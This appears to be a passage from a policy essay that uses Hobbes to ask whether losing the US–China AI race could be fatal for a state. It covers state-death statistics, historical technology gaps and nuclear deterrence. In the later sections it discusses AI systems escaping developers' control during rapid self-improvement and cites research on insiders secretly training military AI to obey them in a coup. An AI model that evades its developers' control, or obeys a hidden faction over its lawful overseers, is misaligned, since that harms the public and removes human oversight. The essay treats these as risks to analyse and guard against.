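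A state can also endanger itself by trying too hard to get ahead. Hobbes's list of the diseases of a state includes an "insatiable appetite" for more territory, monopolies that gather the country's treasure in a few private hands, and large numbers of corporations, which he compares to "worms in the entrails of a natural man". A government that let a few AI companies become enormously rich and powerful to beat a foreign rival would run a risk Hobbes described.

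Foreign enemies can also destroy a commonwealth. In chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that sovereignty is "subject to violent death, by foreign war", so he thought a state could suffer what people fear in the state of nature. But its subjects need not die with it. Once the enemy has finally won and the old government can no longer protect anyone, subjects may seek protection wherever they can find it, including from the conqueror.

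In chapter 20, Hobbes says that a defeated man promises obedience so that the victor will spare his life and leave his body free. This promise, rather than the victory, gives the victor a right to rule him. In the book's "Review and Conclusion", Hobbes adds that a victor who kills a man has overcome him but has not conquered him. Many of his first readers faced this choice in 1651, when royalists had to decide whether to promise loyalty to the government that had beheaded their king. Hobbes told them that people who submit give the enemy only part of their property, while those who refuse lose all of it.

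Hobbes put little value on national independence for its own sake. The city of Lucca had "Libertas" written on its towers, but he denied that a citizen of Lucca was any freer from the demands of his government than a subject of the sultan in Constantinople. The liberty belonged to the city, which could resist or invade other cities. On this view, a people could lose an AI race, and their independence with it, and still have the protection they wanted a state for.

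That conclusion depends on a victor who will accept submission. In October 1904, the German general Lothar von Trotha announced that his troops would shoot any Herero found inside the colony's borders, armed or unarmed. Berlin withdrew the order within months, but the authorities then held survivors in camps where thousands more died. Hobbes assumed that a conqueror would want living subjects because they would be useful to him. A conqueror with very capable AI might need their labour much less. Ferguson recalls that the number of American farm horses fell from about 20 million to 1.6 million after engines replaced them. He borrows the comparison from the historian Matthew Lowenstein, who was writing about people ruled by superintelligent machines. It would also apply if a government had such machines and no use for the people it ruled.

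Hobbes's rival kings still protect their subjects' work, so their subjects may live quite well as long as neither side wins. The United States and China could likewise compete over AI for decades while people in both countries went to work and sent their children to school.

### How often states have died

Tanisha Fazal, a political scientist at the University of Minnesota, made the first systematic study of how states die. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) defines state death as "a state's formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state". By this definition Korea died in 1905, five years before Japan annexed it. From 1816 to 1945 a state disappeared every three years on average, or about 43 in all. There were only about a third as many states then as there are now. About a quarter of all states died violently. Roughly half of those that have died violently since 1816 later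 came back, and this was more likely if their people had resisted being absorbed.

Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of anonymous study notes on Fazal's 2004 article, gives somewhat different earlier figures: 50 deaths among 202 states, 35 of them violent. By that count, 17% of states died violently, rather than a quarter. The two estimates probably use different lists of states, since Fazal has also published revisions to the standard list that scholars of war use. By either estimate, violent death was a real danger for a nineteenth-century state.

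*State Death in the International System* (2004) found only a weak link between a state's power and its survival. The states most likely to die were buffers, which lie between two rivals. According to the study notes, a buffer's risk of violent death at any given time was about 2.4 times that of other states, while alliances made no clear difference. Each rival would often have been content to leave the buffer alone, but feared that the other would take it first. This is the distrust Hobbes describes, but here it destroys a third state rather than one of the rivals.

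The weak link with power does not show that a technological lead is harmless. The index of power that Fazal used combines measures such as population, troops and steel production, so it is a poor measure of whether one army could fight another on equal terms. The list of states also excluded most of the African kingdoms that Europeans conquered, because a state needed at least half a million people and diplomatic recognition to be included.

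Other scholars have used wider definitions. According to the Asian Review of Books' review of *Before Colonization*, Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths list many non-Western states of the nineteenth century, including short-lived ones such as Dagestan, which lasted from 1834 to 1859. Fiji, Korea and Cambodia died and later returned, usually when colonial rule ended. Lemke, in *How States Die*, counts far more states because he includes any state-like organisation that controls a populated territory, whether or not other governments recognise it. He treats Somalia's collapse in 1991 as a death, as Hobbes would have.

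After 1945, violent state death almost stopped. The law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro found the same pattern when they looked at losses of territory of any size. They compiled 254 possible conquests between 1816 and 2014, and *How war became a crime* (2022) gives their averages:

| Period | Chance that a state would lose territory in a given year | Average area lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1816–1928 | 1.33% | 295,000 square kilometres |
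| 1928–1948 | 1.8% | 241,000 square kilometres |
| 1948–2014 | 0.17% | 14,950 square kilometres |

An average state's expected yearly loss, which is the chance multiplied by the area, fell from about 3,900 square kilometres before 1928 to about 25 after 1948. Small states also did well. Pengl and co-authors show that the average size of an independent state halved over the twentieth century, although many people had thought war would leave only larger and larger states.

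Hathaway and Shapiro attribute much of the decline in conquest to the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war and, by implication, the right to keep what they won by it. Fazal emphasises a norm against conquest that the United States promoted and enforced after the Second World War. Nuclear weapons are a competing explanation, since they appeared in the same years as that norm and made war between great powers far more dangerous. Trade also gave countries access to resources that they might once have had to conquer.

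Governments kept trying to control their neighbours, but they more often replaced a foreign leader than moved a border. The Soviet Union installed a friendlier government in Hungary in 1956 and claimed no Hungarian land. Fazal counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths, even though the United States wanted neither country's territory. Counting only lost territory therefore underestimates what weak states have lost since 1945.

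### Whether the protection is weakening

Fazal has become more pessimistic about the norm. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, she asked in *Putin is breaking 70 years of norms by invading Ukraine* whether the norm was dying and answered, "Not necessarily — but maybe." By March 2025, in *Conquest Is Back*, she described it as "now crumbling". Her main worry was that Russia would keep Ukrainian land and other governments would recognise the transfer, which might tempt them to try conquest themselves.

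The ban on annexation has always needed someone to enforce it. In the Columbia Law School interview *Professor Monica Hakimi on Territorial Conflict and International Law*, Hakimi says that American power helped uphold the ban even for countries the United States had no duty to defend, such as Kuwait. She thinks China now cares less about the ban than about its wider contest with the United States. If she is right, the AI race is between the ban's main enforcer and a power whose support for it is weakening.

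Recent seizures of territory have mostly been limited. The political scientist Dan Altman observes that states now tend to grab a small piece of territory quickly and then try to avoid a war, as Russia did in Crimea in 2014. Russia's full invasion of Ukraine, an attempt to take a whole country, remains an exception. Public opinion may still set some limits too. *Contemplating Conquest*, by Cavari, Efrat and Yair, surveyed Israelis after Israel seized Syrian territory in December 2024 and found more support for military control of the land than for settling or annexing it. The erosion of the norm makes it more likely that a weak state will lose a province, but there is much less evidence so far that whole states will start disappearing again.

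### The American nuclear monopoly

Ferguson compares the AI race to the nuclear contest of the late 1950s and early 1960s, when both superpowers had the bomb. The years from 1945 to 1949 are a better test of what a state can lose by falling behind, because the United States had nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had none.

The Soviet Union lost no territory in those four years and gained influence. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June Soviet forces blocked the land routes to West Berlin. The American lead achieved so little partly because it was smaller than it looked. The United States had 13 atomic bombs in the middle of 1947 and about 50 a year later. It kept none of them assembled, and only about 30 aircraft could carry them. The Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe.

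American restraint mattered too. The philosopher Bertrand Russell was among those who wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. He argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. Truman's government never made such a threat, but Stalin could not have known that it wouldn't, and within weeks of Hiroshima he had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. The outcome suggests that a short lead in even a revolutionary weapon may not be enough to defeat a large state, though it is less reassuring about a longer lead or a less restrained leader.

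### The Soviet lag in computing

Soviet engineers built some of Europe's best computers in the 1950s. In the late 1960s, the government decided to base its main line of machines on IBM's System/360 instead of Soviet designs, and the country fell further behind in the following years. In 1983 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet general staff, privately told the American journalist Leslie Gelb that his country could not catch up in modern weapons without an economic revolution, and he wondered whether it could have one without a political revolution.

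The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, although no rival had attacked it and it still had thousands of nuclear warheads. Russia kept the weapons and the Soviet seat on the UN Security Council, but about a quarter of the territory and half of the population went to 14 other states. So a state that loses a technological race can lose land even if nobody takes it by force.

Nationalism, low oil prices and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms all contributed to the Soviet break-up, and the economy was failing in many ways besides electronics, so it would also be wrong to blame the break-up on computers. Hobbes's remark about the Low Countries fits the case better than his remarks about conquest. Soviet citizens could see that people in the West lived better under a different form of government, and fewer and fewer were willing to defend their own.

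### Qing China and the Opium Wars

China was much further behind Britain in 1839 than the Soviet Union ever was behind the United States. Britain went to war after Chinese officials destroyed opium belonging to British merchants. Its steamships could tow warships up rivers against the current and destroy Chinese junks almost at will. In 1842 China gave up Hong Kong Island, opened five ports and paid a large indemnity. In a second war British and French troops reached Beijing, and in 1860 the British burned the emperor's Summer Palace. Russia used the crisis to take around a million square kilometres in the north-east with hardly any fighting.

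The dynasty nevertheless ruled until 1912. Britain wanted trade more than it wanted hundreds of millions of new subjects, and none of the foreign powers would have let another take the whole country. China lost territory and control over its tariffs, and foreigners accused of crimes there answered to their own consuls. This loss falls between dependence and annexation on the scale.

The Taiping rebellion, a civil war that lasted from 1850 to 1864, killed perhaps 20 million people, many times more than both Opium Wars. Defeat abroad contributed to the rebellion by damaging the dynasty's finances and reputation, though famine, religion and ethnic resentment were causes too. As in the Soviet case, falling behind did more harm by weakening the government at home than by inviting conquest.

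### Peoples whom industrial powers conquered

At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed about 10,000 Sudanese soldiers and lost about 50 of its own. Britain and Egypt then ruled Sudan until 1956.

Ethiopia's two wars with Italy show how much the size of the gap matters. In 1896 the Ethiopian army defeated the Italians at Adwa with modern rifles bought from Europeans, including Italians. In 1935 Italy came back with aircraft and poison gas and conquered the country within eight months. Ethiopia was by then a member of the League of Nations, and most of the world's governments imposed sanctions on Italy, but the sanctions did not cover oil. British and Ethiopian forces drove the Italians out in 1941. A weaker state can catch up by buying what it lacks, but it may fall behind again if its rival keeps improving.

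Treaties with Britain did not always protect Indian states from conquest. Fazal points out that Britain signed treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab, and that many Indian rulers took such treaties as recognition that they governed states. Britain never sent embassies to these three states, and it later annexed them all. Death by conquest could also be very bad for a state's people. *When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen, 2012) lists forced migration, regional instability and famine among its possible consequences.

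### What separated the survivors from the rest

In these cases, the stronger side could rule the weaker one only when the gap between them was very large. Machine guns gave Britain that ability in Sudan, but a few dozen atomic bombs did not give it to the United States in 1948. The number of years by which a country trails is a poor measure of the gap, because a one-year lag might be harmless if the technology changes slowly or the weaker side can buy the new weapon abroad.

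A nuclear deterrent has protected states even when they were far behind a rival. No state with nuclear weapons has been conquered, although only about ten have ever had them, and for less than a century. The Soviet Union's weapons could not prevent its breakup, because a government cannot use them on its own discontented citizens.

Allies have a mixed record of protecting states. Iraq conquered Kuwait in two days in August 1990, and a coalition led by the United States restored it within seven months. Poland had promises from both Britain and France in 1939, but Germany and the Soviet Union still divided it. Alliances have no clear statistical link to survival, perhaps partly because states in danger are the most eager for allies. Norms against conquest also depend on powerful countries being willing to fight for the victim, as they were for Kuwait but not for Ethiopia.

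The United States and China both have large populations and nuclear weapons, and neither sits between two stronger rivals. If either trailed the other in AI by a few months, history suggests that it would lose some prestige, some customers and perhaps some influence. A wide and lasting gap could make it dependent on the leader. To inflict an existential loss by force, the leader would also need a way around the other side's nuclear weapons, and past technological leads have not provided one.

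Smaller countries have more to fear, including those that are not racing. Poland and Korea were not leading contenders in the rivalries that destroyed them. Fazal singles out Taiwan as a concern because Beijing claims that it is already part of China, much as Putin denied that Ukraine was a real country. Taiwan also makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. If each superpower believed that the other would use those chips to gain a decisive lead, Taiwan would be in the position of the old buffer states, whose neighbours invaded because they feared each other.

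## Whether an AI lead could become permanent domination

A technological lead has never let one nuclear power conquer another. People who think AI will be different usually rely on the concept of a decisive strategic advantage, which Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as technological and other advantages large enough to achieve "complete world domination". A state might have such an advantage and never use it, and the definition doesn't specify how long the domination would last. The stakes for the loser are existential only if the leader does take over and nobody can later undo it.

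Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a decisive advantage would end the contest. Competition for the largest economy is not a race in this sense, because no country ever becomes rich enough to end it. If AI cannot provide a decisive advantage, a country that comes second may still catch up, and the losers will together be too strong for the winner to rule.

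The argument that falling behind could be fatal has six premises:

1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. A lead in AI therefore grows.
3. The leader can turn better AI into military power.
4. That power is enough to overcome nuclear deterrence.
5. Rivals cannot catch up, steal the technology or sabotage it in time.
6. The winner uses its advantage to dominate the others, and nobody can later free them.

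States with neither nuclear weapons nor an ally that would use them on their behalf have more to fear, because a rival would not need to overcome nuclear deterrence.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, put most of these premises together in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He predicted that AI could do the work of AI researchers by about 2027, and that huge numbers of copies could then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He compared the likely result to the Gulf War of 1991, in which American-led forces with a technological lead of 20 or 30 years destroyed a large Iraqi army and lost very few soldiers. He wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake", in a passage that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote as the essence of the case for racing. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison leaves out nuclear deterrence.

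### AI research that speeds itself up

The case for recursive self-improvement starts from the fact that AI researchers do most of their work on computers. An AI system that can write code and run experiments can therefore help build its successor without waiting for anyone to build a factory. OpenAI's "automated research intern" is one sign that this has begun, and Rendall and colleagues think the role coding agents now play in AI engineering is arguably another. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would be advancing more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

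Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much each improvement adds to the research effort and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Suppose the first doubling of an AI's ability takes 12 months. If progress accelerates so that each doubling takes two-thirds as long as the one before, the first four take about 29 months in total. If it slows so that each takes a quarter longer, they take about 69 months.

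Sceptics expect the slower pattern. Miles Brundage and Grace Werner, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, point to diminishing returns from adding more data and computing power. Experiments also need chips, so a lab with a million AI researchers might not have enough chips to keep most of them busy. But better algorithms could let the same chips do more. The events of 2026 are good evidence that AI helps with AI research, but we can't yet tell from them which of the two patterns progress will follow.

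If progress accelerates, a lead can grow even though the follower is never more than seven months behind. In the faster example above, the AI of a follower seven months behind is about two-thirds as capable as the leader's during the first year, about a third as capable after 29 months, and about a twelfth after 34. But if the leader then runs into a limit, such as the supply of electricity, the follower reaches the same limit seven months later and the gap closes, so the leader would have to use its advantage before then.

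Bostrom thought a single winner was likely if AI went from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks. Competitors in past technological races had usually been months or a few years apart, so the first project would probably complete the transition before the next one started it.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the rivalry between the United States and China, describes a slower way for a lead to grow. Labs with more computing power can run more experiments, so they discover more efficient ways to train models, and they will gain still more as their models take over the research. One objection is that imitation is easier than discovery. A trailing lab can train its models on answers from the leader's models, a practice called distillation, and it can see from the leader's success which ideas are worth trying.

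### How far behind China is

Chinese models are close behind American ones. The research group Epoch AI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measure the gap in months. Other sources give the difference in test performance. Caixin Global (2026) reports a figure from Stanford University's AI Index, and *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports one from Bloomberg Intelligence. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, also gives a difference in test performance.

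| Source | Period | China's gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, on the model DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Stanford, in Caixin Global | 2026 report | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6%, after averaging 10–15% over the previous year |
| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% |

The small percentages are compatible with a gap of several months, because the last few points on a hard test can take a long time to gain. They may also hide differences that matter more in a war. In July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) judged that the Beijing company Moonshot's new model had "all but erased" the American lead, because it had beaten the best American models at one kind of coding. But British and American government testing, reported in UK AISI and CAISI's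 *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking.

China is much further behind in computing power. Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026) studied it for Epoch AI in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They used satellite photographs of the cooling equipment to estimate how much electricity the computers could draw, and sales figures to work out which chips were inside. They estimate that the working chips have as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 36,000 and 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world,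 and the top of the range would be about 12%. They expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

One site could be unrepresentative, but the figures for chip production are similar. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. Fast memory is the main bottleneck at present. A longer analysis by Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but its advantage in computing per unit of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Tian and Wen, 2026) suggests that plentiful electricity could help China narrow the gap, but extra power is of limited use without enough chips.

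China's models are better than its own chips alone would suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that ten times as much computing power would give a lead of one to two years, but the measured gap is usually shorter. Anthropic credits Chinese labs with excellent researchers, but attributes their closeness to smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation. Reuters found independent evidence of distillation when it reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which showed increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, November 2026).

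The United States is now trying to stop Chinese labs from using data centres abroad. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Until then, those companies could use Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. American labs have meanwhile tightened their defences against distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the two measures as a sudden threat to tactics that Chinese developers have long relied on.

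The first effects have been delays. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.AI has had to delay its next flagship model. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but would expect to take a year or more if it lost all its computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. China has narrowed a larger gap before, one of 14 months recorded by Epoch AI.

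American policy could also shrink the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

Anthropic's paper describes two scenarios. In the first, the United States stops chip smuggling, closes off foreign data centres and disrupts distillation, and by 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead and pulling away. In the second, it does none of this and China is only a few months behind. The balance of power then shifts towards China because it adopts AI faster and sells it more cheaply. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so it would profit from the policies it recommends. The forecast lead also depends on the government enforcing several difficult policies at once.

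Even a two-year lead might not give a country a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progressing through numbered levels of capability. A decisive advantage may require a wide gap, such as level 30 against level 15, though people who favour racing seem to assume that at some level being one level ahead is enough. If it took 15 levels, a seven-month lead would be decisive only if the leader's AI was gaining more than two levels a month, while a two-year lead would be decisive at less than a third of that pace. So how dangerous a lead is depends on how fast AI is improving as well as on the lead's length in months.

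### From better models to a stronger army

Anthropic's paper argues that once a model can find weaknesses in software or coordinate a swarm of drones, the government that controls it can use it in the field "in weeks, not years". The claim is most convincing for cyberattacks, because a state can copy software immediately and needs no new weapons. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month of 2026 than they had in all of 2025. A hostile government with the same model could have looked for such bugs to exploit.

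*Engines of Power* (2023), by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, gives the best-known reason to expect AI to change military power more slowly. It draws lessons from how electricity changed armed forces, since both are general-purpose technologies, which people can use in almost any industry. Such technologies eventually affect nearly everything an army does, but factories, training and organisation take decades to adapt to them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe, without endorsing them, as an example of the view that a quick turn from better AI to military dominance is rather unlikely. On this view, military strength would still depend mainly on having many important weapons, such as drones, and robots may be improving too slowly to build them much faster in the near future.

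The same objection applies to Dario Amodei's September 2026 prediction that a Chinese lead would put China in a position to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that a country whose models score better on tests must still find the minerals, build the factories and train the soldiers to field drones. One country could also lead in models while another led in robotics or in putting AI to use. Domination depends on whether one side can do something to the other that the other cannot counter, and a general lead in AI does not establish that.

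China seems to be relying on AI improving gradually. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI across the economy rather than to build artificial general intelligence (Chan, 2026). Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which China accepts models a year or two behind the American ones but puts them into far more robots, drones and missiles. That strategy could win if progress is gradual. But if American models became superintelligent before Chinese ones did, according to the essay, China's lead in drones would look less impressive.

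It is hard to judge whether a superintelligence could get around the need for factories. It could design better machines and plan their production, but the first of them would still have to be built using existing factories and mines. The need for factories would therefore limit the leader most in the first months or years of its lead, and the lead may not last longer than that.

### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

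A country deters a nuclear attack by having weapons that would survive one and could strike back. It hides them in submarines, moves them on trucks or buries them in hardened silos. To disarm it, an attacker would have to find and destroy almost all of these weapons, stop anyone from giving the order to fire them, or shoot down the missiles launched in response.

AI might help with each of these. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that AI could locate missiles and submarines from intelligence data, and that swarms of autonomous weapons could quickly knock out command centres. Rendall and colleagues cite others who fear a missile defence that lets nothing through. The trend is older than modern AI. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that more accurate weapons and better sensors were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy.

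An attacker would need to be nearly perfect. If the defender has 100 missiles and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the attacker has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 99%, it would need a 99.99% chance against each missile. Missile defence would improve the odds, but even if the attacker could shoot down nine out of ten of the missiles that survived, it would still have a 10% chance of losing at least one city.

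These chances may not be independent, however. A new sensor that revealed one submarine might reveal all of them, so deterrence could fail suddenly. But a good decoy could save many missiles at once.

Research from the RAND Corporation, which advises the US government, gives several reasons to think nuclear deterrence will last. In a 2025 RAND volume on the AI race, the political scientist James Fearon argued that countermeasures could thwart attempts to disarm a nuclear power, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. RAND's Edward Geist stressed deception in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), since AI can help a country hide its weapons as well as find its enemy's. Writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani also doubted that AI would end mutual deterrence. In all of these arguments, the defender has an advantage because only a few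 of its weapons need to survive, while the attacker must be confident that almost none will, without being able to test its plan against the real forces.

These arguments may not apply to something much cleverer than the people making them. Rendall and colleagues compare humans speculating about superintelligence and nuclear deterrence to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They add that a threat isn't necessarily improbable because it is hard to imagine. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives no particular reason to think that a way to disarm a nuclear power exists.

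A leader in AI might also dominate a nuclear rival without attacking its weapons. Nuclear weapons deter invasion much better than they deter hacking, bribery, propaganda or economic pressure, and the Soviet Union's arsenal did not stop the country from breaking up. A state with far better AI could make a rival dependent on it, or help a friendlier government into power, without doing anything that seemed to justify a nuclear war. This may be a more plausible way for a nuclear power to lose its independence than a surprise attack, though it would probably give the victim more time to respond.

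### Theft and sabotage

A country that falls behind can try to steal the leader's models by copying their weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a framework that ranks a lab's security from 1 to 5. Only level 5 would keep out the best-resourced state hackers if they made the lab a top priority. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and they could not reach level 4 or 5 with a few months of quick fixes. If that is right, the leader could lose much of its expensive lead in a single theft.

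The stolen weights would be less useful to a country with fewer chips. With a twenty-fifth of the leader's computing power, it could run only a twenty-fifth as many copies at the same speed, so the leader's AI would still do far more research. If progress were very fast, the thief might also have to steal a new model every few weeks. AI may also make theft harder, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge, because a lab could use many AI systems to find and fix its own security weaknesses.

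A state that is behind could try to slow the leader down by corrupting a training run, disrupting the power supply or, at much greater risk, launching a preventive attack on a data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that nobody can currently protect a data centre reliably against such sabotage, but they note that cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target, even in wars between states that are good at them. Sabotage also works only if the follower notices the danger in time, and a lab might keep its best model secret while the model does most of its useful research.

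Theft and sabotage are probably the strongest objection to the idea that a lead of a few months would be decisive. This objection is weaker if the leader has much more computing power and has spent years improving its security.

### What the winner would do

The winner can dominate others only if it keeps control of its own AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an explosive acceleration in AI research would make control harder, because developers would have less time to test each system before the next one replaced it. The speed that would put one country far ahead would therefore make it less likely that any human government was in charge at the end. Bauschard finds the same tension in Amodei's essay, in which he warns that AI may escape human control but assumes that China's AI would obey the Chinese government.

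A winner that kept control might decide not to dominate, as the United States never used its nuclear monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union. But a winner that expected its advantage to disappear would have a reason to use it while it could. Its rivals could not safely rely on its restraint, particularly if its next leader might be less restrained.

Making domination permanent is harder than achieving it. Conquered states have often regained their independence, partly because empires depended on soldiers, policemen and officials who could refuse to obey or go home. Anthropic argues in its paper that powerful AI could remove this limit on authoritarian rule by watching and repressing people without human enforcers. If so, past recoveries are less reassuring, because a defeated country might have no one on the other side to win over. This is the best reason to think that losing to an authoritarian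 state with such AI could be existential even if very few people died. Yet Anthropic expects an "ongoing contest for advantage" rather than a final victory for anyone, and warns that the word "race" can falsely suggest a finish line.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to illustrate how doubts about a decisive advantage affect the case for racing. Each number below represents how good the outcome is for a country, given its own choice and its rival's. The order of the numbers matters more than their exact values.

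| A country's choice and its rival's | Case for racing | After their objections |
|---|---|---|
| It races, the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back, the rival races | 0 | 0 |

The case for racing treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is always the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower value to a race between both countries because of its dangers, and to racing alone because it may not bring a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer always better. But under their revised values, a country that can't tell what its rival will do still has reason to race, because racing leaves it better off if the rival races too and no worse off if the rival holds back. Their case against racing therefore relies heavily on the further claim that a country that holds back makes its rival less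 likely to race.

### Whether a company could dominate states

Under Bostrom's definition, the winner does not have to be a state, and companies currently train the best models. A lab can use a new model for its own research before officials know what the model can do. The government review that Trump ordered in June is voluntary and presumably would not cover a model that a lab never released.

The nearest precedent is the East India Company, a British trading company that had around 200,000 soldiers in the early nineteenth century and ruled much of India. It had an overwhelming advantage over many Indian states, but never over Britain. Parliament regulated it from 1773, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858.

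An AI lab is in a weaker position than the East India Company was, because it has no army. Its data centres stand on a state's territory and use electricity that the state can cut off, and the police can arrest its executives. To dominate its own government, it would have to become powerful enough to resist these measures before the government noticed and intervened. It would then have to deal with the other nuclear powers.

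A small group inside a lab could more plausibly take over a state than defeat one. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could do the work of those others. If the armed forces came to depend on a lab's systems, somebody at the lab could secretly train the systems to obey him and so gain control of the state's weapons. Governments can guard against this by inspecting the systems they buy and using more than one supplier. A rival lab facing bankruptcy or a corporate takeover can turn to the courts, but after a coup there might be no independent court left to protect it.

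### What evidence would change the odds

Outsiders may be slow to see some of the most important evidence. Labs do not publish everything their internal models can do, and a navy that learned to track every enemy submarine would try to keep that ability secret. The table lists evidence that would make each premise more or less likely, including some that only governments or the labs could check.

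| Premise | More likely if | Less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | Labs improve their models faster each year without using more chips | AI does most of the research but models improve no faster than before |
| A lead grows | Chinese models fall 18 or 24 months behind and stay there | Chinese labs keep matching new American models within months, despite the November chip rule |
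| Better AI becomes military power | Armies take AI-designed weapons from first sketch to mass production within months | Forces with weaker models and more drones keep winning |
| That power overcomes nuclear deterrence | A navy can follow all of a rival's submarines, or a missile defence stops large attacks with realistic decoys | In military exercises, AI that hides weapons keeps beating AI that searches for them |
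| Rivals cannot catch up, steal or sabotage in time | Labs repeatedly keep out the best state hackers in realistic tests | A state steals a frontier model and soon has it running on a large scale |
| The winner dominates for good | A government can control very capable AI reliably and no longer needs many people to police its subjects | Developers lose control of their systems more often as the systems improve |

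## What changes when rivals believe the winner takes all

Governments have to decide how much to spend and whom to trust before they know whether an AI lead could become permanent, so they act on what they believe. Everyone in Hobbes's state of nature is in the same position, because each person is the judge of his own danger.

### How a belief can start a fight

Suppose two farmers live side by side with no common power above them, and neither wants to attack the other. As in the earlier example, each has reason to strike first if he thinks the chance of a fatal attack is above 6%.

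1. The first farmer hears a false rumour about his neighbour and puts the chance at 8%.
2. Nobody has the authority to correct him, so he may act on his own judgement as long as he is sincere.
3. He starts collecting weapons and allies.
4. The second farmer, who had put the chance of an attack at 1%, sees this and raises his estimate to 30%.
5. The second farmer arms too, and the first takes this as proof that the rumour was true.

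Each farmer is now in real danger from the other. Even if the second farmer doesn't believe the rumour, he has reason to fear his neighbour once he knows that his neighbour believes it.

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton called this kind of belief a self-fulfilling prophecy. His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers hear it is failing and withdraw their money. The AI race differs from the bank in that believing the leader will dominate the world doesn't give the leader the means to do it. But the belief can give each rival a reason to stop the other by force, and then they really are a danger to each other's lives.

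In chapter 27 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that a man living under a government commits a crime if he kills someone merely because he expects that person to kill him later, since he has time to ask the sovereign for protection. In the state of nature there is no sovereign to ask, so the expectation may be enough to justify killing. Even there, he should seek peace while he has any hope of it. A government that wanted to justify an attack in Hobbes's terms would therefore have to believe both that losing the race would be fatal and that it had no hope of a safe agreement.

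A government can reasonably take precautions against defeat without believing it would probably be fatal, because even a small chance of losing everything is worth great effort to avoid. But it also has to consider how its rival will respond to those precautions. The first farmer went wrong partly by believing a rumour and partly by thinking of his weapons only as protection.

### What Americans say about losing

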